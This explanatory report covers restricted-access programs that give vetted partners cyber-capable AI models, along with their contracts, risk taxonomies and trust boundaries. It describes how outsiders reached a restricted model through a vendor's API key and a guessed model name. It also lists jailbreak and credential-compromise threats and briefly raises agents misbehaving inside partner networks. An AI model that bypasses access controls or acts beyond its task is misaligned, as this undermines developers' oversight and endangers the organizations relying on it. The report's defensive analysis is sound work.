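# Trust boundaries when vetted partners run a dangerous AI model on their own systems

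## How restricted-access programs work and where the trust boundary lies

In a restricted-access program, an AI developer gives a model, or a version with weaker safeguards, only to users it has approved. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such programs, chiefly for cybersecurity. Approved organizations, or partners, can use capabilities that the developer withholds from the public to find weaknesses in their own software, test their own defenses and write fixes.

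Developers withhold these capabilities because the work is dual-use. Anthropic explained in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the skill that helps a security team find and fix a flaw also helps an attacker exploit it. A developer that blocks all such requests also blocks defenders, and Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. Vetting users means the developer doesn't have to judge every request on its wording alone.

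### Basic terms

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it, including by training away its refusals. Most customers never get a copy. They send text to the developer's servers and receive answers through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program make requests of another. An agent is a model connected to tools. It can open files, run commands, read the results and choose its next step, sometimes for hours without a person stepping in.

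A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use. An exploit is working code that uses the flaw to do something the software's owner did not allow. A patch repairs the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not yet know about, so no patch exists.

A trust boundary is a point past which one party can no longer enforce its own rules and must rely on another party's conduct or controls. The developer can refuse a request while it is on the developer's servers, but once the answer reaches the partner, the developer has to rely on the partner to protect it. A partner that sends its source code to a developer also has to trust the developer with it.

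### Anthropic's programs

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic opened Project Glasswing to give selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and allowed an attacker to crash a machine remotely. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

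On June 2, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it was adding about 150 partners to the first group of roughly 50. The new partners came from over 15 countries and from industries such as power, water, healthcare and communications. By then the first group had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

About a week later, on June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Mythos 5 on national security grounds. Anthropic had just launched the model, which it described as an upgrade for Glasswing's members. In *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026), The News International reported that the government partly reversed the order about two weeks later, restoring access for a set of "trusted" American organizations.

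In October Anthropic began moving Glasswing's members into a wider scheme, the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers:

- Defense Access covers incident response, the analysis of malicious software, and checking whether reported vulnerabilities are real. Individuals can apply as well as organizations.
- Red Team Access covers authorized simulated attacks and the writing of exploits, for up to 75 users in an organization.
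- Specialized Access covers attack tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, for up to 25 users. Existing Glasswing members go here.

The newest model in all three tiers is Claude Mythos 5.2, which TrustList's software directory entry, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, dates to November 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes it as the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which is on general sale. The two differ in their safeguards, the filters that intervene when a request looks dangerous. So a partner receives, in effect, a permission attached to an account. An intruder who takes over that account gets everything the permission unlocks without needing access to the weights.

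Each permission covers one field. Joining the cyber program relaxes the cyber safeguards but not the biology ones. Biologists use a separate program, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic built with the US government. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced the first participants, and researchers can now apply through the program for access to Mythos 5.2. OpenAI runs a similar program for life sciences and asks applicants to show who they are, where they work, and that their research fits their institution's mission.

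### OpenAI's Daybreak

On August 10, 2026, OpenAI split its security program, Daybreak, into two tiers (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue gave approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, without the outer layer of filters that screens cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of the same model with further training for security work.

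OpenAI measured the effect of the two tiers on requests for advanced attack work, such as getting around a login or chaining several flaws into one exploit. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its ordinary filters and 2.0% with the filters off, under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the filters made almost no difference for these requests because the model itself still refused, and it took retraining to change that.

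Those figures measure willingness rather than skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on a benchmark of turning known flaws into working exploits, and on an OpenAI test of finding new flaws and judging their severity. It did worse on a second OpenAI test that also scores the quality of the vulnerability report, which OpenAI believes is because its reports are sometimes shorter and less detailed. Sol also did better on a harder exploit test with a limit of 300 steps, though the gap narrowed at 600. The extra training therefore had mixed effects on skill but made the model much more willing, so much of what OpenAI restricts under Red is the willingness to do work that the general model often has the skill to do.

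OpenAI has also changed what each tier includes as its models have grown stronger. By late November, according to OpenAI, Blue no longer reduced refusals on the newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, so partners needed Red for that. The strongest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a separate approval on top of Red. Individuals can apply for Blue, while Red is for organizations, with a few exceptions. Approval takes effect only after an administrator turns on access for particular people or projects.

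Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) said that the leading developers were converging on a strategy of selective access and that, as a side effect, they now help decide which defenders work with the best tools.

### Two meanings of "on their own systems"

Running a dangerous model on a partner's own systems usually means that the partner points the model at its own code and networks, while the model stays on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls. It can also mean that the partner has a copy of the weights and runs the model on its own machines.

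A developer that hosts its model can refuse a partner's next request or close the account. It can also cut off every partner at once, as happened in June when a single government order suspended access to Mythos 5. That suspension also showed partners that their defensive work could stop overnight for reasons that had nothing to do with them. A developer that has handed over the weights can't block requests or withdraw access in this way.

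Hosted access itself comes in several forms, which divide control differently.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who holds the logs | Who can cut off access | What crosses the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's API | Developer | Developer by default, with exemptions for some partners | Developer | The partner's prompts and code go in; findings, exploits and patches come out |
| Cloud platform | Developer and cloud company | Varies; on one Google service the partner must turn on sharing with Anthropic | Developer, by withdrawing approval; cloud company, by closing the account | The same material, by way of a third company's systems |
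| A partner's product or service | Developer or its cloud host | Developer for requests to the model; partner for what its customers do | Developer can cut off the partner; partner can cut off a customer | The customer's code goes to the partner and on to the model; a finished report or patch comes back |
| Partner-held weights | Partner | Partner | Partner; the developer has only its contract | The model itself |

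Developers also offer restricted models through cloud platforms, where many large organizations already keep their code. Anthropic has offered Mythos models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it added Amazon's separate cloud for US government work in *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026). OpenAI offers both Daybreak tiers on Amazon Bedrock, a service that rents out models from several developers. Involving a cloud provider can leave a gap in oversight. By default, Anthropic requires that people be able to review requests flagged by automated monitors. Bedrock does not yet allow this, so for now Anthropic limits its cyber program there to organizations exempt from its data-retention rule.

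The third arrangement puts the model behind a partner's own product. Anthropic argued for this in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), saying that the riskiest behavior happens when users can steer the model directly, and that a customer who receives only a patch or an alert has much less opportunity to misuse it. Anthropic's own product, Claude Security, uses Mythos to scan a customer's code and returns each flaw with a severity rating and a suggested fix, which a person must approve. OpenAI has a similar program that lets partners such as Cloudflare and Cisco build OpenAI's cyber capabilities into their products, as TechRadar reported in *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Anthropic's argument holds for customers but applies less to the partner, which still has direct access to the model and must now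 also prevent customers from gaining that access through the product.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists partner-held weights as an access option in its cyber program. Meta, however, gave selected researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and the full model then appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network, according to Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank.

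### What there is to lose

The assets at stake in these arrangements differ in how far their loss can be undone. Access is the easiest to recover because a developer that notices a stolen account can close it, but the thief keeps whatever the model produced before then. An output such as an exploit is text or code, and nobody can recall every copy. Losing the weights is worse, since a thief who has them can keep producing outputs indefinitely with no one watching.

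Knowledge of unpatched flaws differs from the other items at risk because it goes out of date. A description of a flaw in widely used software is very useful to an attacker until people install the fix, and much less useful afterward. The danger therefore depends on how many flaws remain unpatched and for how long. Glasswing's many discoveries help defenders fix flaws, but they also add to the danger until the fixes are installed. Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that partners had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. When a program finds flaws faster than anyone can repair them, knowledge of unpatched flaws accumulates, in this case across a couple of hundred organizations.

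The developers hold such secrets too. OpenAI said in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found over 400 flaws in the kernel of one popular operating system, the core that controls the machine. The company said it was still working with others to get these and further findings fixed. For unpatched flaws, Anthropic at first published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the details that lets it prove later what it knew, and when, without revealing the flaw.

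### One scan, from prompt to patch

Suppose a bank has Red Team Access and wants to check its payment software. Trust changes hands at each of these steps.

1. An administrator at the bank assigns the permission. Anthropic has vetted the organization and allows only members of the team named in the application, but it relies on the administrator to add the right people.
2. An engineer starts an agent and points it at the source code. Parts of that code travel to the developer's servers, or to a cloud company's. The bank now relies on them to keep it confidential.
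3. The agent gets to work. The model runs on the host's servers, while its commands run on the bank's machines with whatever permissions the engineer gave it. The developer can examine what passes through the API, but it has no view of the rest of the bank's network, so it relies on the bank to fence the agent in. The bank, for its part, relies on the agent to stay on task. OpenAI advises partners to run such work away from sensitive production systems and the open internet.
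4. The model returns a report, perhaps with a working exploit as proof. Until now the developer's filters could have stopped the exchange. From here on the exploit is a file on the bank's disk.
5. Somebody checks whether the finding is real. This may be an outside firm: Glasswing's members used third parties to sort through the model's findings. The bank then relies on that firm's staff and computers as well as its own.
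6. The flaw turns out to lie in an open-source component that thousands of other companies also use. The bank tells the volunteers who maintain it, and relies on them to keep quiet until they have a fix.
7. The maintainers publish a patch. Every other user now has to install it, and the public fix gives attackers a hint about where to look on machines whose owners are slow.

If the flaw is in the bank's own code, the last two steps are unnecessary because the bank can fix it privately. Otherwise, the information goes to people the developer never vetted, which is how responsible disclosure is supposed to work. A rule that no finding may ever leave the partner would keep such a flaw secret but leave it unfixed.

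OpenAI has described a real case with fewer parties. Its researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to examine V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model found two previously unknown flaws that an attacker could chain together to corrupt memory and break out of one of V8's protective layers. The researchers confirmed the flaws and reported them privately to Google, which fixed them. OpenAI was both developer and user, so this case did not include the handover at step 4, which always occurs with a partner and is the last point at which the developer can enforce anything directly.

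### RUSI's map of the risks

The most systematic public attempt to classify what can go wrong when outsiders get access to a closed model is the RUSI report. Hurel and colleagues drew on three workshops in late 2025 and on 39 experts in all, with support from Google. They sort the dangers into seven categories:

- *Model theft*: an adversary gets a working copy, either by stealing the weights or by distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of the old one.
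- *Capability reconstruction*: an adversary learns enough about how the developer built the model to make something similar.
- *Model manipulation*: someone alters the model itself, for example by planting a hidden trigger, and the change lasts.
- *Jailbreak or safety bypass*: someone gets past the safeguards with crafted inputs and leaves the model unchanged.
- *Accidental exposure*: sensitive material gets out through a mistake.
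- *Credential compromise*: an adversary uses an approved party's stolen login.
- *Access persistence*: access stays open after the authorized period has ended, and somebody uses it.

Weaponization, the use of the model's abilities to do real harm, stands apart as an outcome to which any of these may lead.

The Access–Risk Matrix sets these categories against types of access, from sending queries to changing the model's weights. A rating is high when the access is a primary means of carrying out the threat, medium when it meaningfully helps, and low when it contributes indirectly. Write access to the weights rates as the most dangerous overall. Plain query access, which is what most partners have, is among the least dangerous, but it still rates high for jailbreaks and medium for model theft, weaponization, credential compromise and access persistence. The ratings are based on published research,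 known incidents and expert judgment, and RUSI calls them indicative.

The matrix was explicitly designed for outside evaluators, the firms and researchers who test a model for its developer. Commercial partners differ from evaluators in ways that change the answers. An evaluator may have to jailbreak a model to get an exploit, but a Daybreak Red partner can ask for one and, by OpenAI's figures, get it 95% of the time. The matrix's one high rating for query access therefore describes an obstacle that the program has already removed. Evaluators find weaknesses in the model, while partners find vulnerabilities in software that other people depend on, and the matrix has no category for a leak of those vulnerabilities. It also concentrates on human adversaries and human error and mostly leaves out models that misbehave on their own, which is a real concern for a partner running an agent in its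 network.

The matrix has little on agents in general. For access to tools and connected systems, it rates only two dangers, hidden instructions in material the model reads and backdoors in the tools themselves. It leaves credential compromise blank, although another table in the same report lists it as a risk of that kind of access. The omission is hard to justify in a partner's case, because an agent that works on a company's systems often needs its own logins.

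Credential compromise and access persistence carry over most directly from evaluators to partners, because neither depends on why the outsider was given access. Hurel and colleagues found that both amplify the other threats at every level of access. Persistence may be a harder problem with partners, because the developer can shut an evaluator's account when the evaluation ends, but a bank's security work has no end date.

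## Admitting partners and binding them by contract

A developer has the most control over a partner before granting access, when it can ask questions, demand evidence, set conditions or refuse. Afterward, it depends heavily on having chosen well and on what the partner agreed to in the contract.

### Choosing defenders

A 2025 framework known as differential access offers developers a way to choose. Its aim is to give defenders an advantage over attackers by controlling who can use a model's cyber skills, and how fully. It has three approaches, from loosest to strictest:

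- *Promote Access* suits low-risk capabilities. The developer opens the model to everyone or pushes defenders to adopt it, for instance with discounts.
- *Manage Access* suits medium-risk capabilities. The developer verifies its users and gives more of the model's abilities to those it trusts more.
- *Deny by Default* is for the highest risks, such as a model that would let a criminal gang attack like a state. Only a few chosen defenders get in, and in the extreme case only the developer and governments do.

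Even the strictest approach normally gives some defenders access to the model, because attackers may steal a similar one or build their own. If defenders have nothing comparable when that happens, withholding the model will have made them less safe.

The developer picks an approach by rating the model's cyber skill on a UK AI Security Institute scale from 0 (none) to 6 (a well-resourced state). The model's overall rating is its highest score in any area, so a model with a 2 in one area and a 5 in another is rated 5. Skill is only a stand-in for risk, which also depends on factors such as how cheaply attackers could use the model.

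The developer then rates the defenders on maturity and criticality. Maturity is how well an organization protects itself and how ready it is to use the tools. Criticality is how much other people depend on it. Defenders must also meet a minimum standard, which includes a record of resolving security incidents and no history of malicious behavior.

An illustrative scheme under Manage Access has three tiers. Organizations that score high on both qualities, such as the makers of major operating systems, get the model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security companies and independent researchers get partial access. They could use the model to write an exploit that proves a flaw is real, but not to plan a campaign against a named target. Everyone else gets the model with ordinary safeguards.

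The organizations in the top tier are also prime targets for states, as the framework acknowledges. Breaking into a company that supplies thousands of others opens a way into all of them. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders hid malicious code in a routine software update that reached about 18,000 organizations. If such a company also has a less restricted model, an intruder can take that too. These companies tend to have the best security, but they also face the most capable attackers, so their access may not be safer than a small firm's.

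Water utilities and hospitals are critical but often too poorly protected to meet the conditions. The framework's main solution is to have a security provider use the model on their behalf.

### How the developers choose in practice

Project Glasswing chose partners mainly by how critical they were. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Admission to the newer Cyber Verification Program depends more on the work an organization plans to do. To get Specialized Access, the top tier, even an organization that runs critical infrastructure must show that it has authority to test such systems and must list what it can't do with Red Team Access, one tier down.

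That rule limits exposure better because it withholds the strongest permission from important companies that don't need it. But Anthropic made a large exception for Glasswing's members, who move into the top tier without a new approval for current models. Organizations admitted largely for their importance therefore keep the strongest permission. The differential-access framework suggests regular revalidation, or access that ends when a particular job is done.

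*Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (OpenAI, 2026) lists 17 early participants, eight of them banks or asset managers. Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia are on that list and were also among the Glasswing partners that Quartz (2026) named. An intruder in one of those three companies might find accounts with both developers.

The checks resemble those a bank makes on a new business customer. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an organization fills in a form, an outside company, Persona, verifies the business, and OpenAI then makes its own checks. OpenAI also considers the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen other people's security, and a purchase doesn't guarantee approval.

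For Red Team Access, Anthropic wants evidence it can check independently. An in-house team must provide proof of a security program, such as a recognized certificate, along with the name of its lead and evidence of its skill. A testing firm may need only one credential in its own name, such as a recent credit for reporting a vulnerability. A small firm without one can instead show a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent client reference or redacted report.

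Evidence like this shows that an organization exists and is competent, but it is weaker evidence of loyalty. A patient adversary could set up a real testing firm that meets the small-firm standard, although Anthropic says meeting that standard doesn't guarantee approval.

Anthropic's reasons for turning applicants down deal more directly with where the capabilities might end up. They include the risk that the capabilities could be diverted to someone else or that a government could compel the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

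### OpenAI's contract, clause by clause

Partners in OpenAI's program, originally called Trusted Access for Cyber and now Daybreak, sign an addendum to their ordinary contract. This section describes the version OpenAI had online on August 8, 2026, two days before it introduced the Blue and Red tiers. OpenAI's Daybreak guides from November summarize the rules but don't reproduce a contract. The guides repeat the limit to internal use and the ban on resale, so those terms have carried over, but the wording of other terms may have changed.

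The table classifies each clause by its effect on a breach and by whether OpenAI could discover one without the partner's help.

| Clause | What the partner accepts | Effect on a breach | Could OpenAI learn of it without being told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Warranties | Its application is true, and it will report material changes | Punishes | Sometimes: public records may show a new owner, but not a change in a team's work |
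| 2. Approved uses | Only its own staff use the model, for defensive and authorized work | Punishes | Partly: requests show the task but not who authorized it |
| 3. Cyber abuse | No unauthorized break-ins, data theft or help for sanctioned groups | Punishes; the model's remaining safeguards prevent some of it | Partly, for the same reason |
| 4. Named credentials | Access runs through approved organization IDs, keys and user IDs | Prevents, where OpenAI's servers reject all others | Yes |
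| 4. Need for access | Only staff with a valid need get in | Punishes | Rarely |
| 4. No sharing or selling | No outsider gets the credentials or the capabilities | Punishes | Sometimes: a login from an unusual place is a clue |
| 4. Duty to report | It gives immediate notice of known or reasonably suspected misuse | Detects, if the partner notices and comes forward | Rarely: silence looks the same as good behavior |
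| 5. Suspension | OpenAI can cut off access at its sole discretion | Stops further misuse, and punishes | Does not apply: OpenAI must already suspect something |
| 6. Indemnity | It covers third-party claims against OpenAI, without a cap | Punishes | Usually only once a victim complains |
| Government terms | Government users keep to an approved mission, with no offensive operations | Punishes | Partly: requests may not reveal the mission |

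Only the rule on named credentials prevents a breach directly, because software can enforce it. Most of the others deter breaches by penalizing partners who commit them.

Even an honest mistake on the form breaches the warranty clause, because the company warrants that the form is correct in every respect, while the person who signs it vouches for it only to the best of their knowledge. Failing to report a change in writing is also a material breach. A partner can change a great deal after OpenAI has vetted it, and might be bought by an owner that OpenAI would have refused.

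The rules on approved uses and cyber abuse depend almost entirely on whether the system's owner has given permission. That consent separates a legitimate test from a break-in, and it is usually recorded in a document that OpenAI never sees. The August text listed forbidden activities and then exempted legitimate security work. In November, OpenAI defined abuse as compromising an information system, including dual-use work done with malicious intent, without authorization or beyond what the owner authorized. This definition is easier to understand, but it relies even more on the owner's consent, which OpenAI can't observe.

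The ban on sharing covers credentials and access to the capabilities but not outputs. An employee who emails a finished exploit to a friend therefore doesn't break it, though OpenAI could still object under the cyber abuse clause if the exploit gives practical help to an attacker. The addendum also has no rule about where a partner must store an exploit, who may open it or when to delete it.

OpenAI's ordinary business terms already ban sharing logins or reselling access, and they require customers to promptly report unauthorized use once they know of it. The addendum requires partners to report when they reasonably suspect unauthorized use, including misuse by their own approved staff.

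But a partner has reasons not to report a stolen login. It is responsible for everything done under its credentials, and its usual limits on liability don't apply, so it could have to pay for damage the intruder caused. Reporting the theft could also lead OpenAI to suspend its account without a refund. Not reporting is itself a breach, but it has consequences only if OpenAI finds out. The addendum includes no leniency for partners that report quickly, which seems a mistake in a system that relies so much on partners reporting themselves.

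Suspension is the most useful power OpenAI keeps. OpenAI can use it without proof, notice or going to court, and it works within minutes if OpenAI has noticed the problem. OpenAI can also demand more documents or assurances before letting a partner continue. This is the closest the addendum comes to an audit, since it gives OpenAI no right to visit the partner or examine its systems.

Government users get narrower permission. They can't use their access for general corporate security or commercial products, and their contractors may work only on the approved mission. But they don't have to agree to the indemnity if the law prohibits it. In that case, OpenAI relies mainly on its power to suspend their access.

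### What Anthropic requires

Anthropic has published more about the security it expects inside partner organizations than about its contracts with them. For Defense Access, an organization must use multi-factor authentication, so a password alone isn't enough to log in, and must replace its API keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, the login method must also resist phishing, and long-lived keys are no longer allowed. Red Team Access adds background checks, company accounts, devices under the organization's control and limits on outbound network connections. Specialized Access adds single sign-on, which puts logins under one central system, and managed devices with malware protection.

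Anthropic can enforce a few of these rules itself. In its developer console, a workspace with Red Team Access stays inactive unless API keys are turned off. If an organization has more users than its tier allows, all its workspaces lose access until the number is back within the limit. OpenAI similarly requires single sign-on for Daybreak Red and, by default, accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved internet addresses.

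Other requirements rest on attestation, meaning the applicant's own declaration. Anthropic can't verify from its own servers whether a company ran a background check or whether its network limits work, and its published admission rules don't mention inspections. A false declaration is grounds for removing the partner, but somebody may already have exploited the missing control by the time Anthropic finds out.

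The contract that Anthropic's partners sign is not public. In its *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic says only that it will present any additional program terms to customers before granting access. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether partners face an uncapped indemnity, how quickly they must report a breach, or whether Anthropic can audit them. Anthropic also did not explain its "security requirements" when it applied them to Glasswing's new partners in June. SecurityWeek reported in August that members still had to meet strict security controls, but it gave no details.

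One published term helps with detection. It lets Anthropic keep and review what customers send to and receive from models it designates as covered, even if it had promised a customer zero data retention. Some Cyber Verification Program partners are exempt.

The secrecy matters because these contracts affect people who never signed them. In May 2026, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote to Anthropic that no contract should prevent an organization from warning others about urgent cyber risks, Quartz reported. The same day, Anthropic said it was changing its position to let Mythos users share information about threats, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026). Until then, private contract terms had limited what roughly 50 organizations could tell others about flaws that might affect them.

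### Where contracts stop working

A contract binds the organization that signs it, but many of the people a developer worries about are not parties to it. An intruder with a stolen login has not agreed to any terms. A disloyal employee may have signed a workplace policy, but the developer usually has no direct agreement with that person and must rely on the employer to act. A contract with an American company also gives little protection against a foreign government that can legally order a partner to cooperate. The developer's best chance to guard against this last danger is when it decides whether to admit the partner, so Anthropic's attention to compelled access is sensible.

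Financial penalties also come only after the damage is done. They deter a large bank with a reputation and assets to lose, but they deter a small firm less if it could close instead of paying. Even the bank may think a lawsuit is unlikely, because a victim would first have to trace the attack to the bank's use of the model.

The contract still has some value because most partners are honest, and clear rules tell their staff what is allowed and give their security teams a reason to ask for funding. The suspension clause also lets a developer act on a suspicion without worrying about breaching the contract. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that OpenAI doesn't expect its identity and use checks to prevent all misuse and relies on them in combination with its other safeguards.

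### Who checks the developers?

Many people object to the whole arrangement because private companies choose the partners, write the rules and decide who has broken them. Axios reported that, by June, organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security companies had a lot at stake because access to the best models had become a competitive advantage.

The developers have conflicts of interest when they vet partners. Selective access lets them charge for models they consider too dangerous to release publicly, and a developer that removes a partner loses a paying customer. Both also sell security products, so they may be vetting their competitors. An applicant that Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also reviews the new application. The differential-access framework suggests having a third party do the vetting when the developer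 has such a conflict.

The usual reply is that only the developer can act quickly enough to close an account while an attack is under way. Slow admission also delays defenders' access to tools they may soon need. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals would need advanced defensive tools. It now aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days, which a public agency would probably struggle to match.

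Governments can act quickly. The June order suspending Mythos 5 came three days after the model's launch. But the order affected innocent partners along with any guilty ones, whereas a developer can close a single account.

The need for speed is a good reason to let developers decide when to admit and suspend partners, but a much weaker reason to exempt those decisions from outside review. An outside auditor could examine a sample of admissions and suspensions afterward without delaying any of them, and could check whether partners' declarations about their security were true. The closest existing arrangement is the US government's role in reviewing applications for Specialized Access, Anthropic's top tier. That review covers only that tier and happens before admission rather than after, and Glasswing's existing members don't have to go through it for current models.

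## How outsiders get in through accounts and contractors

A developer approves an organization, but the developer's servers check only credentials, such as a login session or an API key (a string of characters that a program sends with each request). The servers answer any request that carries a working credential. On the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a few people it had never approved began using Claude Mythos Preview. They got in through a company Anthropic had hired, not through a Glasswing partner.

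### The April 2026 case

Bloomberg broke the story on April 21, 2026, in *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). It reported that members of a private online forum had used the model regularly since April 7, though not for cybersecurity. The report relied on documents and one unnamed person. That person supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to the passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026).

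Anthropic confirmed much less. In SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), a spokesperson said the company was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". Anthropic added that it had no indication the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. The spokesperson didn't say who the users were or how they got in.

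Bloomberg's source described the method. An extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* describes a channel on the chat service Discord whose members hunt for information about unreleased models. They used bots to search GitHub and other sites for details that developers had left exposed. One member had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and had permission to use some of them, along with related software. The group then guessed where Anthropic was hosting Mythos, based on the format Anthropic had used for other models, which a data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup, had revealed.

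The group used the contractor's permission to get past the login and the guess to work out what to ask for. Bloomberg's wording suggests that the contractor was its source. If so, the source knew the method firsthand but had an interest in making the affair sound harmless. The group said it wanted to play with new models and had asked Mythos for things like simple websites, partly to avoid detection. It also said it could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

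The contractor's employer was a supplier, not a partner, so stricter screening of Glasswing's partners would not have kept the group out. Developers hire many such companies to test models and rate their answers, often before release.

### What the inquiry found

Anthropic gave a fuller account in a risk report on August 14, which the security blog ai.rud.is summarized in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In April, contractors at data-labeling companies, whose workers produce and grade training examples, exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key. The key gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not reach the model weights or customer data, and they worked through the vendor's environment,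 not the production API.

The forum group isn't named in the finding, so the link between the two accounts is an inference. It is fairly safe because the month, model and vendor route all match, and two weeks from April 7 is April 21, the day Bloomberg published.

Bloomberg's source and the risk report differ on how the group got in. The source described one contractor's existing permission and a lucky guess, while the report describes several contractors and a key taken through a software flaw. The source may have left the flaw out, or each description may cover only part of what happened. The difference matters because some defenses would work against one method and not the other.

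Anthropic responded within 90 minutes of learning about the problem, but the group had already had access for about two weeks.

According to the same report, all traffic from the vendors that collect human feedback ran without the filters that block dangerous biology requests from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people working for these vendors had some 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models in that time. Only the vendors vetted them, even while Anthropic was carefully choosing the far smaller group of Glasswing partners. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

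Anthropic has said little about what it changed because of the April case, apart from closing the route. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security push that began in early April. The company reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, made internal services verify each other's identity, and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The post doesn't mention the forum group, and attributes the push to the spread of AI agents inside the company, the pace of new infrastructure and the likelihood that well-resourced attackers would target Mythos. Cutting access to weights and customer data would also have done little against the forum group, which touched neither.

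### Why one approval creates many ways in

An approved organization may have dozens of people and programs using its permission, and an intruder needs only one of their credentials. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, made this point in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He estimated that thousands of people at the first 40 or so companies had access, and said a leak "was bound to happen". The April group didn't come from those companies, but his reasoning also applies to that group.

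The more people have accounts, the more likely an intruder is to take over at least one. If each of *n* accounts independently has a chance *p* of being taken over in a year, the chance of at least one takeover is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Glasswing has about 200 members, and Anthropic's top tier allows each organization up to 25 users, or up to about 5,000 people in all. If *p* is one in a thousand, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of at least one takeover is over 99% with 5,000 people and about 39% with 500. Real accounts aren't independent, since colleagues share the same network and administrator, so the formula probably overstates this chance. It also leaves out the possibility of losing many accounts together. Even so, a cap on users is one of the few ways a developer can reduce this risk without relying on the partner.

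The April case doesn't show that any foreign intelligence service got in. Lindner said that if a random Discord group had got in, China already had too, and Daring Fireball asked why anyone should assume that Russian, North Korean and Iranian intelligence agencies hadn't. But the group relied on a contractor position that one member already held, and most outsiders have no such position. A foreign intelligence service could still recruit a contractor or get its own person hired, and the vendors have tens of thousands of jobs it could try for.

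Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that access controls are "a policy, not an architecture", and that policies fail. His criticism applies to a rule that relies on a vendor's workers to use only the models assigned to them, but much less to a rule that the developer's own servers enforce.

### Which defenses would have worked

Limiting what each credential could reach would have done the most to stop the April group. Better password protection would probably not have helped at all.

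The most direct control is for the server to check at every request, not only at login, whether the credential may use the requested model. The server first establishes whose credential it is (authentication), then looks up what that identity may use (authorization) and refuses everything else. Because it repeats the lookup each time, a withdrawn permission stops working at the next request.

If Bloomberg's account is right, this check would have stopped the group unless the contractor's permission already covered Mythos. According to the risk report, the key did work for Mythos, so the check might not have stopped them. The check only enforces the list, so someone also has to keep the list short. *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* (Underhill, 2026) quotes Shane Fry of RunSafe Security as saying the users reportedly got in "by just changing a model name".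 Underhill recommends addresses that outsiders can't predict, among other measures. That would have slowed this group down, but every legitimate user has to know the address, so it won't stay secret for long.

The developer can also grant permissions to named people instead of whole companies. When a team shares one key, the developer knows only which company sent a request. With named users, it can give three people at a vendor access to Mythos, refuse everyone else and trace any misuse to one login. This is harder on a labeling platform, which may hold a single key and send requests for everyone who logs in. The developer can't tell those workers apart unless the platform passes on their identities. Named access would have stopped the April group if the contractor had not been approved for Mythos, but an approved contractor could still have let friends use the account, which is an insider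 problem.

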